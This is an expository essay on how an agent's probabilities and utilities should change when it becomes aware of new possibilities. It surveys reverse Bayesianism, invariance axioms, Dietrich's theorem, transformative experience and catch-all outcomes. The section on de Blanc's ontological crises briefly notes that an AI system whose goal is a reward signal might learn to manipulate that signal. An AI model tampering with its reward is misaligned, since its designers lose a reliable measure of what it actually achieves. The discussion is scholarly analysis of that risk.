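In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew imagines that you are wondering about the politics of your friend Jan. You know of three positions, liberal, centrist and conservative, and have no idea how common each is, so you give each a probability of 1/3. You then learn that liberals come in two kinds, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You still have no idea how common any position is, so you give each of the four 1/4, as you would have if you had known of all four from the beginning. "Liberal" now has 1/2 and "conservative" 1/4, although they used to be equal. Pettigrew considers this reasonable and concludes that the ratio rule is wrong.

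Pettigrew rejects the objection that the two kinds of liberal should count for less than a whole category because they are subcategories, like species within a genus. He argues that political categories work differently, since people can gain politically by getting their own position accepted as a top-level category. A category's level is therefore weak evidence of how many people belong to it.

Pettigrew's reasoning is defensible, but it makes your opinion of Jan depend on how many labels you know. Suppose you next learn that conservatives come in three kinds. An even split over the six positions now lowers "liberal" to 1/3 and raises "conservative" to 1/2. Your probability that Jan is a liberal has gone from 1/3 to 1/2 and back without your learning anything about Jan. But the first 1/3 also came from counting labels, so there wasn't much reason to keep it.

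If the 1/3 had come from a poll of people like Jan, it would be a mistake to split the probability evenly over the four positions. "Liberal" should stay at 1/3, divided between its two kinds. As with the singer and the coin, two people can start with the same numbers and reasonably end up with different ones.

Some Bayesians think that the evidence determines exactly which probabilities an agent should have. Pettigrew notes that, for them, the old probabilities play no part in setting the new ones. In one version, agents should be as unopinionated as the evidence allows, which means splitting their probability evenly over the positions they know of. On this view, an agent should keep the old ratios only if the evidence also supports them for the new list of positions.

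### Trying the repairs

The simplest repair is to apply the rule to fewer claims, and Pettigrew examines two ways of choosing them. The first keeps the ratios only between basic claims, which don't have other claims as logical parts. "Landlord", "Bob" and "a tenant" are all basic, so the singer example still causes the same problem. The second, closer to Karni and Vierø's original, keeps the ratios only between the most specific possibilities on the old list. Liberal, centrist and conservative were the most specific possibilities you had for Jan, so this version forbids the even split. It also forbids you to expect a thriller.

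Steele and Stefánsson proposed keeping the ratio between two claims only when the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the choice between them. This holds if both claims are incompatible with the new possibility, or if supposing it true leaves their ratio unchanged. Mahtani tests an early version of this rule. It works for the singer, because neither the landlord nor Bob can be the second tenant, so those two stay equally likely while "a tenant" can become more likely. But heads and "lion" are also both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the rule wrongly keeps them equal too. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads drops to 0.4, and learning about an engraving would make you think a fair coin favours tails.

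In response, Steele and Stefánsson added a second condition, that each of the two claims must also keep its old probability conditional on how things were before. For the coin, that means conditional on heads or lion. With the sensible numbers, the lion's probability is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, instead of 0.5, so the condition fails and the rule no longer applies. For the singer, Bob's probability is 0.4/0.8, which is still 0.5, so the rule does apply. The rule also correctly no longer applies to the affair, the thriller and Jan.

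But these conditions can't guide anyone who has just thought of a new possibility, such as Stonehenge, because you have to know the new probabilities before you can check whether the conditions hold. If they do hold, the unchanged ratio follows by logic. Steele and Stefánsson say openly that they are describing when ratios stay the same, not proposing a norm. The conditions may still help an analyst sort cases afterwards.

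Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks the trouble starts before any question about probabilities arises. He proposes two separate stages. In the first, awareness revision, the agent decides how the claims on its old list correspond to those on its new one. Roussos recommends that it keep whatever earlier reasoning the discovery hasn't disturbed. In the second, belief extension, the agent assigns probabilities, and only then does it apply the ratio rule.

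This suits Mahtani's cases well. The guest can match the old state with "Bob" and keep it as probable as "landlord", while the person with the coin can match the old state with "tails" and keep it as probable as "heads". The numbers alone don't determine the match, but the agent's earlier reasoning might, and that reasoning differs between the two cases. Jan's case is harder. "Liberal" seems to mean the same before and after, which suggests keeping 1/3, but the reason for the 1/3 was that there were three positions, and the discovery has certainly disturbed that. The film case is harder still. The meanings of "thriller" and "comedy" haven't changed, so the ratio rule still requires 0.5 even when they are matched correctly. Roussos describes his proposal as partial.

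Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, allows the discovery to change which prior the agent uses. Suppose an agent considers two priors, one that assigns a claim probability 1/2 and another that assigns it 2/3. The agent has 0.9 confidence in the first prior and 0.1 in the second. It acts on the prior it trusts more, so it begins with 1/2.

The agent then becomes aware of a further question, which splits each old possibility in two. The ratio rule doesn't determine how to split them, so each prior has many acceptable extensions. Suppose the agent considers ten extensions of the first prior and only one of the second. The agent's confidence in the priors also follows the ratio rule, so the first prior's ten extensions get 0.09 each, for a total of 0.9, and the second prior's single extension keeps 0.1. That extension is now the most trusted, so the agent's probability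 for the old claim jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. The priors and the agent's confidence in them have all kept their old ratios, but an outsider would see a violation of the ratio rule.

The same jump happens however confident the agent is in its first prior, as long as it considers enough extensions. If 0.99 confidence is split evenly among a hundred extensions, each gets 0.0099, less than the 0.01 left for the rival. The jump is therefore largely an artefact of counting. An agent that averaged its priors, instead of picking the most trusted one, would give the claim a probability of about 0.517 both before and after. Schipper concedes that picking a single prior is not quite Bayesian.

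The idea behind the model is better than the example. The agent based its prior on a list of possibilities that turned out to be defective, so it is unclear why it should keep trusting that prior's ratios. Schipper thinks the ordinary rule suits minor discoveries and that transformative ones may call for a new prior. In Jan's case, a new prior could work if you had already given some thought to one that gave liberals 1/2. But the model can accommodate almost any shift if you choose the rival priors to fit, and it doesn't help with the coin, where the problem was deciding what the old 1/2 applied to.

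### When nothing but awareness changes

Defenders of the rule can reply that its critics' examples involve more than growing awareness. The rule applies only when awareness grows and nothing else changes, a condition Pettigrew includes in his statement of it. In the case of the affair, a friend also offered an explanation, and in the cinema, you went on to draw an inference about the owner. On this view, the agent in each example first becomes aware of something and keeps its ratios, then learns something and changes them.

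Steele and Stefánsson answer that the second event is hard to understand. You receive no new information between thinking of easy dialogue and expecting a thriller, so it is unclear what you are supposed to have learned. They also reject the idea that "affair" stands for a different claim once you have thought of the party. If every discovery changed what all the old claims meant, the rule would have no old ratios to preserve.

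The two-event reply could also make the rule impossible to violate. If a change in the ratios is enough to show that the agent learned something, no case could count against the rule. Defenders need a way to recognise a pure change of awareness without looking at the ratios.

Sometimes there is a reason to keep the old ratios, as when the participants in Becker and colleagues' urn experiment could see that nobody had touched the old balls. The conservationist would also have one if she came across the word "pest" on a form that every applicant has to fill in, whatever species they plan to release. The question would have been there anyway, so she learns nothing about this moth from seeing it.

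Most new thoughts have a more informative source. The conservationist's moth on a native plant was also evidence about what moths eat. A friend who mentions a surprise party may know something about one. If someone stands to gain from raising a possibility, the agent has to consider why they raised it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) gives this as a possible reason not to apply the ratio rule mechanically in strategic settings.

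Thoughts with no apparent cause are also hard to classify. Mahtani points out that a philosopher may consider three claims for some time, suddenly see how they are connected, and change her mind about one of them without new evidence or new claims to consider. A strict Bayesian can argue that this is irrational because an ideal reasoner would have seen the connection at once. But such a reasoner would probably not have forgotten that films can be difficult to follow, so this defence protects the rule only for agents that seldom need it.

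For everyone else, the rule is probably best used as a default. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, accepts that the rule has exceptions and doubts that anyone will find one without them, but argues that it can still serve as one step in a systematic procedure. For the film, you could start with thrillers and comedies still equally likely, then ask whether difficulty is relevant to genre, and adjust if it is. The practical advantage is that you need a reason for every departure from the old ratios.

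### What an observer can infer from a shift

Suppose the conservationist used to think the moth was three times as likely to eat the cactus as not. After the sighting, she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. An observer who knows only these figures can't tell whether she reasoned well.

The conservationist may have received evidence. One way to check is to find an entomologist who had the same information about the moth but had thought of pests all along, and see whether the sighting lowers the entomologist's odds too. If it does, the sighting itself was evidence about the cactus. If it doesn't, the conservationist's shift came from the new thought or from how she handled it.

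She may also have reconsidered her prior. Perhaps her 3 to 1 came from a report that described the moth as a specialist feeder, and the sighting made her distrust the report. If so, she should also be less sure of other things she took from it, such as how many moths would survive the winter. If only that ratio has changed, this explanation is less likely.

Or she may have made a mistake, for example by letting her alarm about native plants lower her estimate of the moth's appetite for cactus. People often correct a mistake once somebody lays out the possibilities. Someone who lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.4 after hearing about Stonehenge will presumably return to 0.5 when reminded that the coin is fair, but the guest in Bob's flat has no comparable reason to go back.

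The mistake could equally be the observer's. If the observer recorded the old possibilities for the coin as "heads" and "lion", a sensible person's ratio will appear to move from 1:1 to 5:3 for no reason, and someone who wrongly keeps heads and lion equal will appear to have followed the rule.

To forecast how an agent will respond to a discovery, an observer needs to know both the agent's probabilities and how it arrived at them.

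## Carrying values over to new outcomes and actions

An expected-utility calculation needs utilities as well as probabilities, and theorists of unawareness have mostly assumed that discoveries do not change the utilities of old outcomes. Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences, for instance, requires an agent to keep its ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes.

### What invariance requires

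With her original utilities of 100, 0 and −20, the conservationist is indifferent between a thriving cactus and a gamble with a one-in-six chance of eradication and a five-in-six chance of a thriving cactus and wasted resources. After she realizes that the moth might ruin native plants, invariance requires her to remain indifferent at the same odds. The table compares an agent that meets this condition with one that doesn't, when each chooses between a thriving cactus and a gamble with a 20% chance of eradication.

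| | Before the discovery | After, invariance holds | After, invariance fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of eradication that is as good as a thriving cactus | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |
| Utility of a thriving cactus | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected utility of the 20% gamble | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Choice | Gamble | Gamble | Thriving cactus |

The agent in the last column ranks the three outcomes in the same order as before. She has only become less willing to risk wasting resources, perhaps because thinking about pests has made her wary of interventions in general. She maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery, but with different utility functions.

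A change in the numbers alone doesn't show that invariance has failed. Suppose an analyst puts the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. Waste was at 0 before the discovery, and a thriving cactus was at 0.17. Afterwards, the bottom of the scale is waste plus ruined native plants, which had a utility of −320 before rescaling, so waste moves up to 0.71 and a thriving cactus to 0.76. But a thriving cactus is still one-sixth of the way from waste to eradication, so her tastes haven't changed.

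Invariance doesn't restrict the value of the new outcomes. The conservationist assigned −200 to eradication with ruined native plants, but 50 or −2,000 would also have satisfied the axiom.

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018) proved in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences* that invariance follows from the theory's other axioms, so nobody can reject it and keep all the others. If an agent's attitude to old gambles shifts, the agent must have violated awareness consistency or failed to maximize expected utility at one of the two stages, even if it kept all its old probability ratios.

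### Whether surprises change people's attitude to risk

*Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?* (Ma and Schipper, 2017) tested the assumption on 437 people at the University of California, Davis. In the first phase, participants made 16 choices between a lottery and a sure payment, which varied from $9 to $16.50. The lottery had five prizes between $0 and $21 and paid $13.39 on average. The third phase repeated these choices.

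The groups differed only in the middle phase, which used another lottery with prizes of $0, $8, $14, $20 and $25. A control group saw everything. A second group saw only the three highest prizes, and found out about the $0 or the $8 if it came up, from a red notice that began "Surprise!" Going by the prizes they could see, this lottery paid $17.32 on average, more than any of the sure payments. It really paid $13. Two more groups knew that some prizes were hidden, and one of these also knew how many. The last group saw every prize but not how likely the two lowest were. (The experimenters told participants only how likely the prizes were relative to one another, because probabilities that added up to less than 1 would have given the secret away.)

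Ma and Schipper found no significant effect of the surprises, though they had expected one. In the third phase, the groups valued the original lottery about equally, and those that had met hidden prizes had not changed their valuations significantly more or less than the control group. The one significant difference was among the 138 participants who chose consistently in both phases, and it involved the group with missing likelihoods, not the groups with hidden prizes.

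Ma and Schipper acknowledge that this is fairly weak support for invariance. They measured attitudes to a single lottery, and about two-thirds of the participants switched back and forth between the lottery and the sure payments in at least one phase, which makes small effects hard to detect. Learning that a lottery can also pay $8 is only a mild surprise. Ma and Schipper cite field studies in which people became more risk-averse after living through violence or war, but those people had suffered a great deal as well as discovering something new.

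An earlier experiment did find an effect. In *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion* (Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, 2016), people who had faced lotteries with very incomplete information later avoided high-variance lotteries more than others did. Ma and Schipper suspect this was an artefact. The earlier lotteries had seven prizes and the later ones only two, so participants may have thought some prizes were still hidden. If so, they were wary of the experimenters, and their attitude to known risks may not have changed.

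### Becoming cautious about new states

Someone can keep their attitude to familiar gambles and still be wary of unfamiliar ones. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, model an agent that starts out maximizing expected utility with a single probability function. After a discovery, it may have a set of probability functions, and it ranks each act by its lowest expected utility across the set, a rule called maxmin expected utility.

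Suppose, as before, that the conservationist treats pests as an expansion of her old states and gives them a total probability of 0.2. Releasing the moth is then worth anything from −8 to 16, depending on how she divides the 0.2 between a pest that eats the cactus and a pest that doesn't. She has no idea how to divide it, so her set contains every division. She judges the release by its lowest value, −8, and keeps uprooting by hand, which is worth 0. If she had split the 0.2 evenly, releasing the moth would have been worth 4 and she would have released it.

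That choice alone doesn't show that she has stopped maximizing expected utility, because someone who gave the whole 0.2 to the worse of the new states would choose the same way. Her attitude to bets does show it. Assume that she values small sums of money in proportion to their size:

- A $100 ticket that pays if the moth becomes a pest and eats the cactus is worth nothing to her, because the lowest probability in her set is zero.
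- A $100 ticket that pays if it becomes a pest and doesn't eat the cactus is worth nothing to her either.
- A $100 ticket that pays if it becomes a pest at all is worth $20.

No single probability function fits these prices, since the first two probabilities would have to be zero and add up to 0.2.

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid require that the old states remain unambiguous after the discovery and that their relative likelihoods stay the same, as in the ratio rule. The conservationist meets both conditions. On this account, ambiguity aversion is a systematic preference for betting on old states over newly discovered ones. They also extend the ratio rule to agents that had a set of probability functions before the discovery.

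*Ambiguity and awareness* presents a model with the opposite change, in which an agent has several probability functions because its awareness is limited, and generally ends up with fewer as its awareness grows. Which model fits better probably depends on whether a discovery mostly settles questions or raises new ones. But the first model is enough to show that an agent can satisfy every expected-utility axiom before a discovery, respond in an orderly way, and violate independence afterwards. Karni and Vierø's theorem rules this out only because it assumes expected utility both before and after the discovery.

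### Dietrich's theorem

Invariance applies to outcomes that stay on the agent's list. Dietrich also allows outcomes to split, merge or drop out, and he doesn't rely on lotteries with given probabilities. His agent has a separate list of states, list of outcomes and set of preferences in each context, where a context may be a moment in time or a way of presenting the choice. He adapts six of Savage's axioms. Completeness and transitivity, state independence and non-triviality apply within each context. The other three link contexts:

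- The sure-thing principle: states in which two acts have the same outcome don't affect the choice between them, even if the agent starts describing those states differently.
- Comparative probability: which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize, even if the list of outcomes has changed.
- Fine division: the agent can always divide its states more finely by bringing in something like a series of coin tosses, which it treats the same way in every context.

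Dietrich proves that an agent satisfies all six axioms exactly when it maximizes expected utility in each context and follows three rules in moving between them. For outcomes on both lists,

new utility = a × old utility + b, with a greater than zero.

For events on both lists,

new probability = k × old probability.

The third rule is that enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have the same probability in every context.

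Much of the link between utilities in different contexts comes from the sure-thing principle. It implies that if two contexts have the same states, the agent ranks any two acts it can conceive of in both contexts the same way in each. The two utility functions therefore represent the same preferences over acts with shared outcomes, so on those outcomes they can differ only in their zero point and unit.

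The probability rule, which is the ratio rule, resembles the utility rule but is stricter. It fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two shared events. The utility rule only keeps two shared outcomes in the same order, because some choice of a and b will turn any pair of utilities into any other pair in that order. It restricts how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another only when there are at least three shared outcomes. When a new state takes some of the probability, k must fall below 1, whereas a and b seem only to set the units of utility. This suggests that we could choose the units so that utilities never change.

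Dietrich shows that this isn't always possible. Here is an example with three lists of prizes:

| | Nothing | Book | Concert | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 0 | 1 | 2 | not on the list |
| Second list | 0 | not on the list | 2 | 4 |
| Third list | 0 | 2 | not on the list | 4 |

Any two of these lists share only two prizes, ranked in the same order, so the agent follows the utility rule. But the first two lists together imply that a trip is worth four books, while the third implies that it is worth two. No choice of units makes all three lists agree. Dietrich proves that a suitable choice always exists if at least two outcomes appear on every list, but here only "nothing" does.

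The example works because the book drops off the list and then comes back. This can't happen to an agent that only adds and splits outcomes. Any outcome on both an early list and a late one was also on every list in between, so an analyst can scale the utilities on each list to match the one before it, and each outcome will have the same utility wherever it appears. So if awareness only grows, Dietrich's axioms allow the agent to keep its old utilities for as long as the old outcomes stay on the list.

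### When a coarse outcome splits

Suppose someone values a job with a certain firm at 10 and a rival offer at 9. She then realizes that the firm will assign her to either research, which she values at 14, or sales, which she values at 2. Other outcomes, whose utilities haven't changed, fix the scale, so the old and new numbers can be compared.

Dietrich calls utilities "classical" if the value of a coarse outcome is always the weighted average of the values of its parts. If w is the probability of research, this requires

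14w + 2(1 − w) = 10,

so w is 2/3. If she thinks research is twice as likely as sales, the job is still worth 10 and she still takes it. If she thinks they are equally likely, the job is worth 8 and she takes the rival offer. In that case an observer could say that she used to expect research without having put it into words, or that the old 10 was a mistake, or that her tastes have changed. Her choices fit all three.

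Dietrich's axioms don't settle which of these explanations is right, because his utility rule applies only to outcomes on both lists, and neither research nor sales was on the old one. She could even value research at 8 and sales at 5 without violating the axioms, though she valued the job at 10 before she looked into it. This seems irrational, but she didn't have the two departments in mind when she settled on 10. Dietrich also doubts that classical utilities are realistic, since it is hard to see how someone could average over versions of an outcome they haven't conceived of.

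If she can choose the department herself, noticing the difference is valuable. She picks research and gets 14 instead of 10. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, turn this into a theorem about an agent that is about to perform its best available act, A, and could first stop to distinguish two ways of doing it. They assume that A's current utility equals the utility the agent expects it to have after reflection:

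U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities the agent might find that the two versions have, and q is the probability of the first version if it does A. They also assume that the agent thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ. The larger of two different numbers is greater than their weighted average, as long as both have some weight. So if reflection is free, the better version has a higher expected utility than A has now. For example, if the job-seeker thinks she is equally likely to find that the departments are worth 14 and 2 or that both are worth 10, she can expect to end up with 12.

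If reflection uses up resources, the agent should continue as long as the expected gain from the next round is at least as great as the value of the resources it uses. If successive rounds have expected gains of 2, 1 and 0.5, and each uses resources worth 0.75, the agent should stop after two.

Reflection can also resolve conflicts. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. They see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it, until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. In a bargaining model of such cases, both sides expect to gain from finding out that they care about different aspects of what they are dividing. A similar result holds for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but not for chess or poker, where the players know that reflection won't reveal a shared interest.

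London and Mohseni point out that coherence arguments assume a settled utility function, and conclude that a rational agent should "refine, then maximize." An agent can follow this advice and still maximize expected utility, by weighing the expected gain from reflection against the time and effort it takes. But someone who knows such an agent's present utilities can't predict what it will do after reflecting, because those utilities give only the average of what it expects to find.

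### Values that only experience can reveal

London and Mohseni assume that an agent can have expectations about values it hasn't worked out yet. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this isn't possible for some of the biggest decisions in life. Someone deciding whether to have a child may care a lot about what being a parent will feel like. Paul thinks they can learn this only by becoming a parent, just as a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room can't learn what it is like to see red from other people's descriptions. If so, prospective parents can't put a value on one of their options, and they can't use the theory of rational choice to decide what to do. Having a child may also change what they want.

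Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, grant that some people care about this and that only experience can reveal it. They think such a person's trouble is best understood as unawareness. Prospective parents don't know what all the possible experiences are, whereas in ordinary uncertainty one knows the possible experiences but not which of them one will have. New parents may discover a kind of tiredness they hadn't known existed, in which one can still function reasonably well. Or they may discover that their enjoyment of other people's company now depends on how sociable their child is, which they had never thought about.

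People who expect their awareness to grow can still reason about how they will value an outcome afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson propose that if you suppose that a more aware version of yourself, otherwise unchanged, would give an outcome a certain value, you should give it that value too. If you don't know what the value would be, you should average over the possibilities:

v(outcome) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(outcome),

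where each vᵢ⁺ is a value function you might have once you are more aware. Suppose you think there is a 0.5 chance that you would value being a parent at 60, a 0.3 chance of 20 and a 0.2 chance of −40. Its value to you now is 30 + 6 − 8 = 28, and you should have a child if remaining childless is worth less than that. (The average is correct only if you are sure that your awareness will grow, don't expect your probabilities for the relevant events to change, and don't mind which values you end up with.) The same method applies to an outcome that you can describe only as "something I haven't thought of."

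It isn't obvious where the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 should come from. Steele and Stefánsson suggest basing them on people who resemble you and have already had the experience, and on how similar decisions have turned out for you. Parenthood can also change what you want, and they say you should defer only to future selves that you regard as more enlightened, not to ones that merely have different tastes. They concede that this principle may rarely apply.

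This seems a good answer to the claim that rational choice is impossible in such cases, since rough estimates are still estimates, but it is less convincing when the change is very large. The formula works only if your present and future values are on the same scale, and the natural way to put them on one is to find outcomes that both selves value equally. Someone whose feelings about work, sleep, money and travel have all changed may have no such outcomes.

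### Translating an AI system's goal into a new world model

A designer who gives an AI system a goal faces a version of this problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the utility function may no longer be defined. For example, designers might give a system that models the world using classical physics the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and specify that goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the system switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it isn't obvious which states of the new model count as success.

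Designers could avoid this problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about what happens in the world. The signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

His own procedure translates states of the new model into states of the old one. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. In these models, the agent's actions affect which state comes next, and each state determines the probabilities of the agent's observations. The translation, φ, assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. A second translation goes from old states to new ones.

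De Blanc looks for translations that let each model simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's result there, and translating that result back should give an answer as close as possible to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match. A computer search then looks for the pair of translations with the smallest total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

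He tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It first believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers there are five. The last row below shows the same translation for a different goal, standing in the third of the four old locations.

| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
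|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old location | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old location 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old location 3 | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal is harder to translate. The old location 3 was both third from the left and second from the right, and in the longer corridor these are different locations. The procedure chooses second from the right and gives the middle location half as much utility. That is a reasonable guess, but the agent's old utility function didn't favour either reading.

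The search also leaves room for choice. It found several translations that no small adjustment would improve, and de Blanc reports the best from ten runs. Another might have scored best under a different measure of error. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change or the new model divides time into different steps.

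A more serious limitation is that every new utility is an average of old ones, so no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst. The conservationist's old utilities ran from −20 to 100, so this method could never give her the −200 and −320 that she assigned to outcomes with ruined native plants. If it matched "cactus eradicated, native plants ruined" with "cactus eradicated," the natural match for a model that did not include native plants, it would value the new outcome at 100. In the same way, it would value both research and sales at 10.

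de Blanc suggests that designers could specify a whole family of possible models in advance and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, but only for the models that its designers had thought to include.

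## Providing for what has not yet been conceived

An agent that has been surprised before can expect more surprises and act on that expectation without knowing what they will be. Patients do this when they avoid a newly approved drug for fear of side effects that nobody has identified yet. Economists have tried to fit such caution into expected utility theory by giving the unidentified outcome a probability and a utility. If that works, it may restore the complete list of possibilities that the coherence argument requires.

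### A probability and a utility for "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add one item, x, to the agent's list of outcomes. It stands for "none of the outcomes I know of" and may cover one outcome, many or none. They then build states as in their earlier work, by assigning a known outcome or x to every act. With two medicines and two known outcomes, success and failure, there are now 3² = 9 states. Four are fully describable, and in the other five at least one medicine leads to x.

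Karni and Vierø insist that people must be able to settle any bet the agent makes, which limits what the agent can have preferences about. Nobody can promise to deliver x in a state where both medicines have familiar results, because nothing new will have turned up. But someone can promise to deliver whatever is discovered, if anything is. An act f may therefore pay x only in the five states that involve a discovery. For acts of this kind, the usual expected-utility axioms, plus a requirement that the value of x not depend on what the act pays elsewhere, give

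V(f) = Σ π(s)u(f(s)) over describable states + Σ π(s)u\*(f(s)) over the other states.

Here π is the agent's probability function. The function u\* agrees with u on known outcomes and has one extra value, u\*(x), for the unknown.

Suppose a patient assigns probability zero to the three states in which the old medicine leads to x, because the medicine has been in use for years.

| | Old medicine succeeds | Old medicine fails |
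|---|---|---|
| New medicine succeeds | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| New medicine fails | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| New medicine does something unknown | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Let success be worth 100, failure 0 and x −200. Then

EU(old) = 0.60 × 100 = 60

EU(new) = 0.72 × 100 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.10 × (−200) = 52

and she takes the old medicine. If x had never occurred to her, and the four describable states had the same ratios, the old medicine would still be worth 60 but the new one would be worth 80. The catch-all reverses her choice whenever she values x below −120. It can also work the other way. In one of Karni and Vierø's examples, someone who finds the unknown exciting chooses the new medicine, although their earlier theory could predict the old one.

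An observer can in principle infer both numbers from choices. Suppose the patient is indifferent between a prize she gets if neither medicine does anything unknown and a lottery that gives the same prize with a chance of 0.9. Her probability for a discovery is then 0.1. To find u\*(x), the observer offers her two options that differ only if there is a discovery. In that case, one gives an ordinary failure for certain, and the other gives a two-thirds chance of success and a one-third chance of the newly discovered outcome, whatever it is. With her utilities these are equally good, since 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × (−200) = 0.

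We can also detect her suspicion without mentioning unknown outcomes. She would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, yet she takes the old one. If she had only success and failure in mind, betting on a medicine would be like taking it, so these two choices would be inconsistent.

If the new medicine turns out to cause loss of smell, that becomes a known outcome, x covers only what is still unknown, and the nine states become sixteen. Karni and Vierø's axioms preserve the probability ratios among the four old describable states and among the groups of states that replace the other five. But they don't determine how much probability moves between the four states and those groups, so the patient may come to expect more surprises, fewer, or as many as before. For example, exploring part of the Earth leaves fewer surprises to expect, but discovering the structure of DNA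 made people realize how much else they didn't know.

As in their earlier theory, the axioms don't restrict the utility of a new outcome, so the patient doesn't have to assign a utility of −200 to losing her sense of smell just because it used to be part of x.

### Cooling the planet

Steele and Stefánsson discuss a decision with higher stakes, which is whether governments should try to slow climate change by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere (solar radiation management). Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried the technique on the scale required, and most of the possible side effects are unknown. A policy-maker lists the events she can think of, E₁ to Eₙ, and adds a column headed "??" for whatever she may have left out.

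Suppose she would go ahead if she were sure that one of the listed events would happen, but she decides against it overall. If she maximizes expected utility, an observer can infer that she expects "??" to be bad, and can put a limit on how bad. Say that going ahead is better than holding back by 10 on the listed events, and that "??" has a probability of 0.2. If d is the advantage of going ahead given "??", her refusal means that

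0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × d < 0,

so d is below −40. Caution about the unknown is therefore compatible with maximizing expected utility.

The same method works within a single event. "Severe smog" might divide into "severe smog, with natural systems otherwise unaffected" and "severe smog, with some other change". An observer can work out what she expects from the other change by comparing her preferences given smog in general with her preferences given smog alone.

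The method fails if she suspects that every event on her list leaves out some important feature, as the filmgoer's list of genres left out how difficult the dialogue was. Steele and Stefánsson call this a complete refinement. She then considers no event fully described, so her preference given E₁ already reflects whatever she fears she has missed. A policy-maker who values going ahead at 30 given E₁ but subtracts 20 for what she may have overlooked would make the same choices as one who values it at 10 and suspects nothing, and an observer would have no baseline for telling them apart. Karni and Vierø's x has a similar limitation, because it stands for outcomes other than success and failure, not for unnoticed differences between successes.

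### Where the numbers could come from

For Karni and Vierø, u\*(x) expresses an emotion such as fear or excitement about the unknown. Steele and Stefánsson think it usually reflects more than emotion. For example, the policy-maker might expect disruption because she judges that the unforeseen effects of major technologies have generally been disruptive. People also routinely reason with vague possibilities. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of swooping magpies in particular. Unlike the cyclist, who leaves out only details that don't matter to the choice, the policy-maker worries that she has missed some that do.

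Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a rule for estimating the probability of a surprise from past surprises. An agent samples objects one at a time and can't conceive of any particular object until it appears. It can still have beliefs about whether the next one will be new. After T draws that have produced k different objects, the rule is

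P(the next object is new) = (αk + θ)/(T + θ)

P(the next object is one already seen n times) = (n − α)/(T + θ),

where α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. A higher θ means that the agent expected more novelty from the start, and a higher α means that past novelties do more to make it expect others. One can picture an urn that at first holds only a black ball of weight θ. Whenever the agent draws black, it has found something new. It puts the ball back along with another black ball of weight α and a ball of a new colour of weight 1 − α. Whenever it draws a colour, it puts the ball back with another of the same colour.

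Suppose the conservationist has records of 20 releases of foreign species, with 5 different kinds of result. If θ is 1 and α is 0.5, the chance that the next release will have a new kind of result is 3.5/21, or about 0.17. If the records showed 12 kinds of result, the chance would be about 0.33. With α at 0, it would be about 0.05 in both cases, because the number of kinds already seen would make no difference.

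Schipper proves that the beliefs of an agent that maximizes expected utility follow this rule if and only if its preferences among bets satisfy certain conditions. One condition is that the agent considers two sequences equally likely if they contain the same pattern of repetitions in a different order. Two bets are enough to determine both parameters. Suppose the agent has seen one object once and then another twice, and would pay at most 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next object is new, and at most 12.5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is the object seen once. If the agent values small sums in proportion to their size, α is 0.5 and θ is 1. The rule also agrees with reverse Bayesianism, because a new object raises T but leaves each n unchanged, so the probabilities of all the known objects shrink by the same proportion.

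This gives the probability of surprise a reasonable basis when an agent repeatedly faces similar situations. Releases of foreign species may be similar enough. But nobody has repeatedly cooled the planet, so the policy-maker would have to decide which past technologies to count, and her answer would depend heavily on that choice. The rule also doesn't estimate how good or bad a novelty would be.

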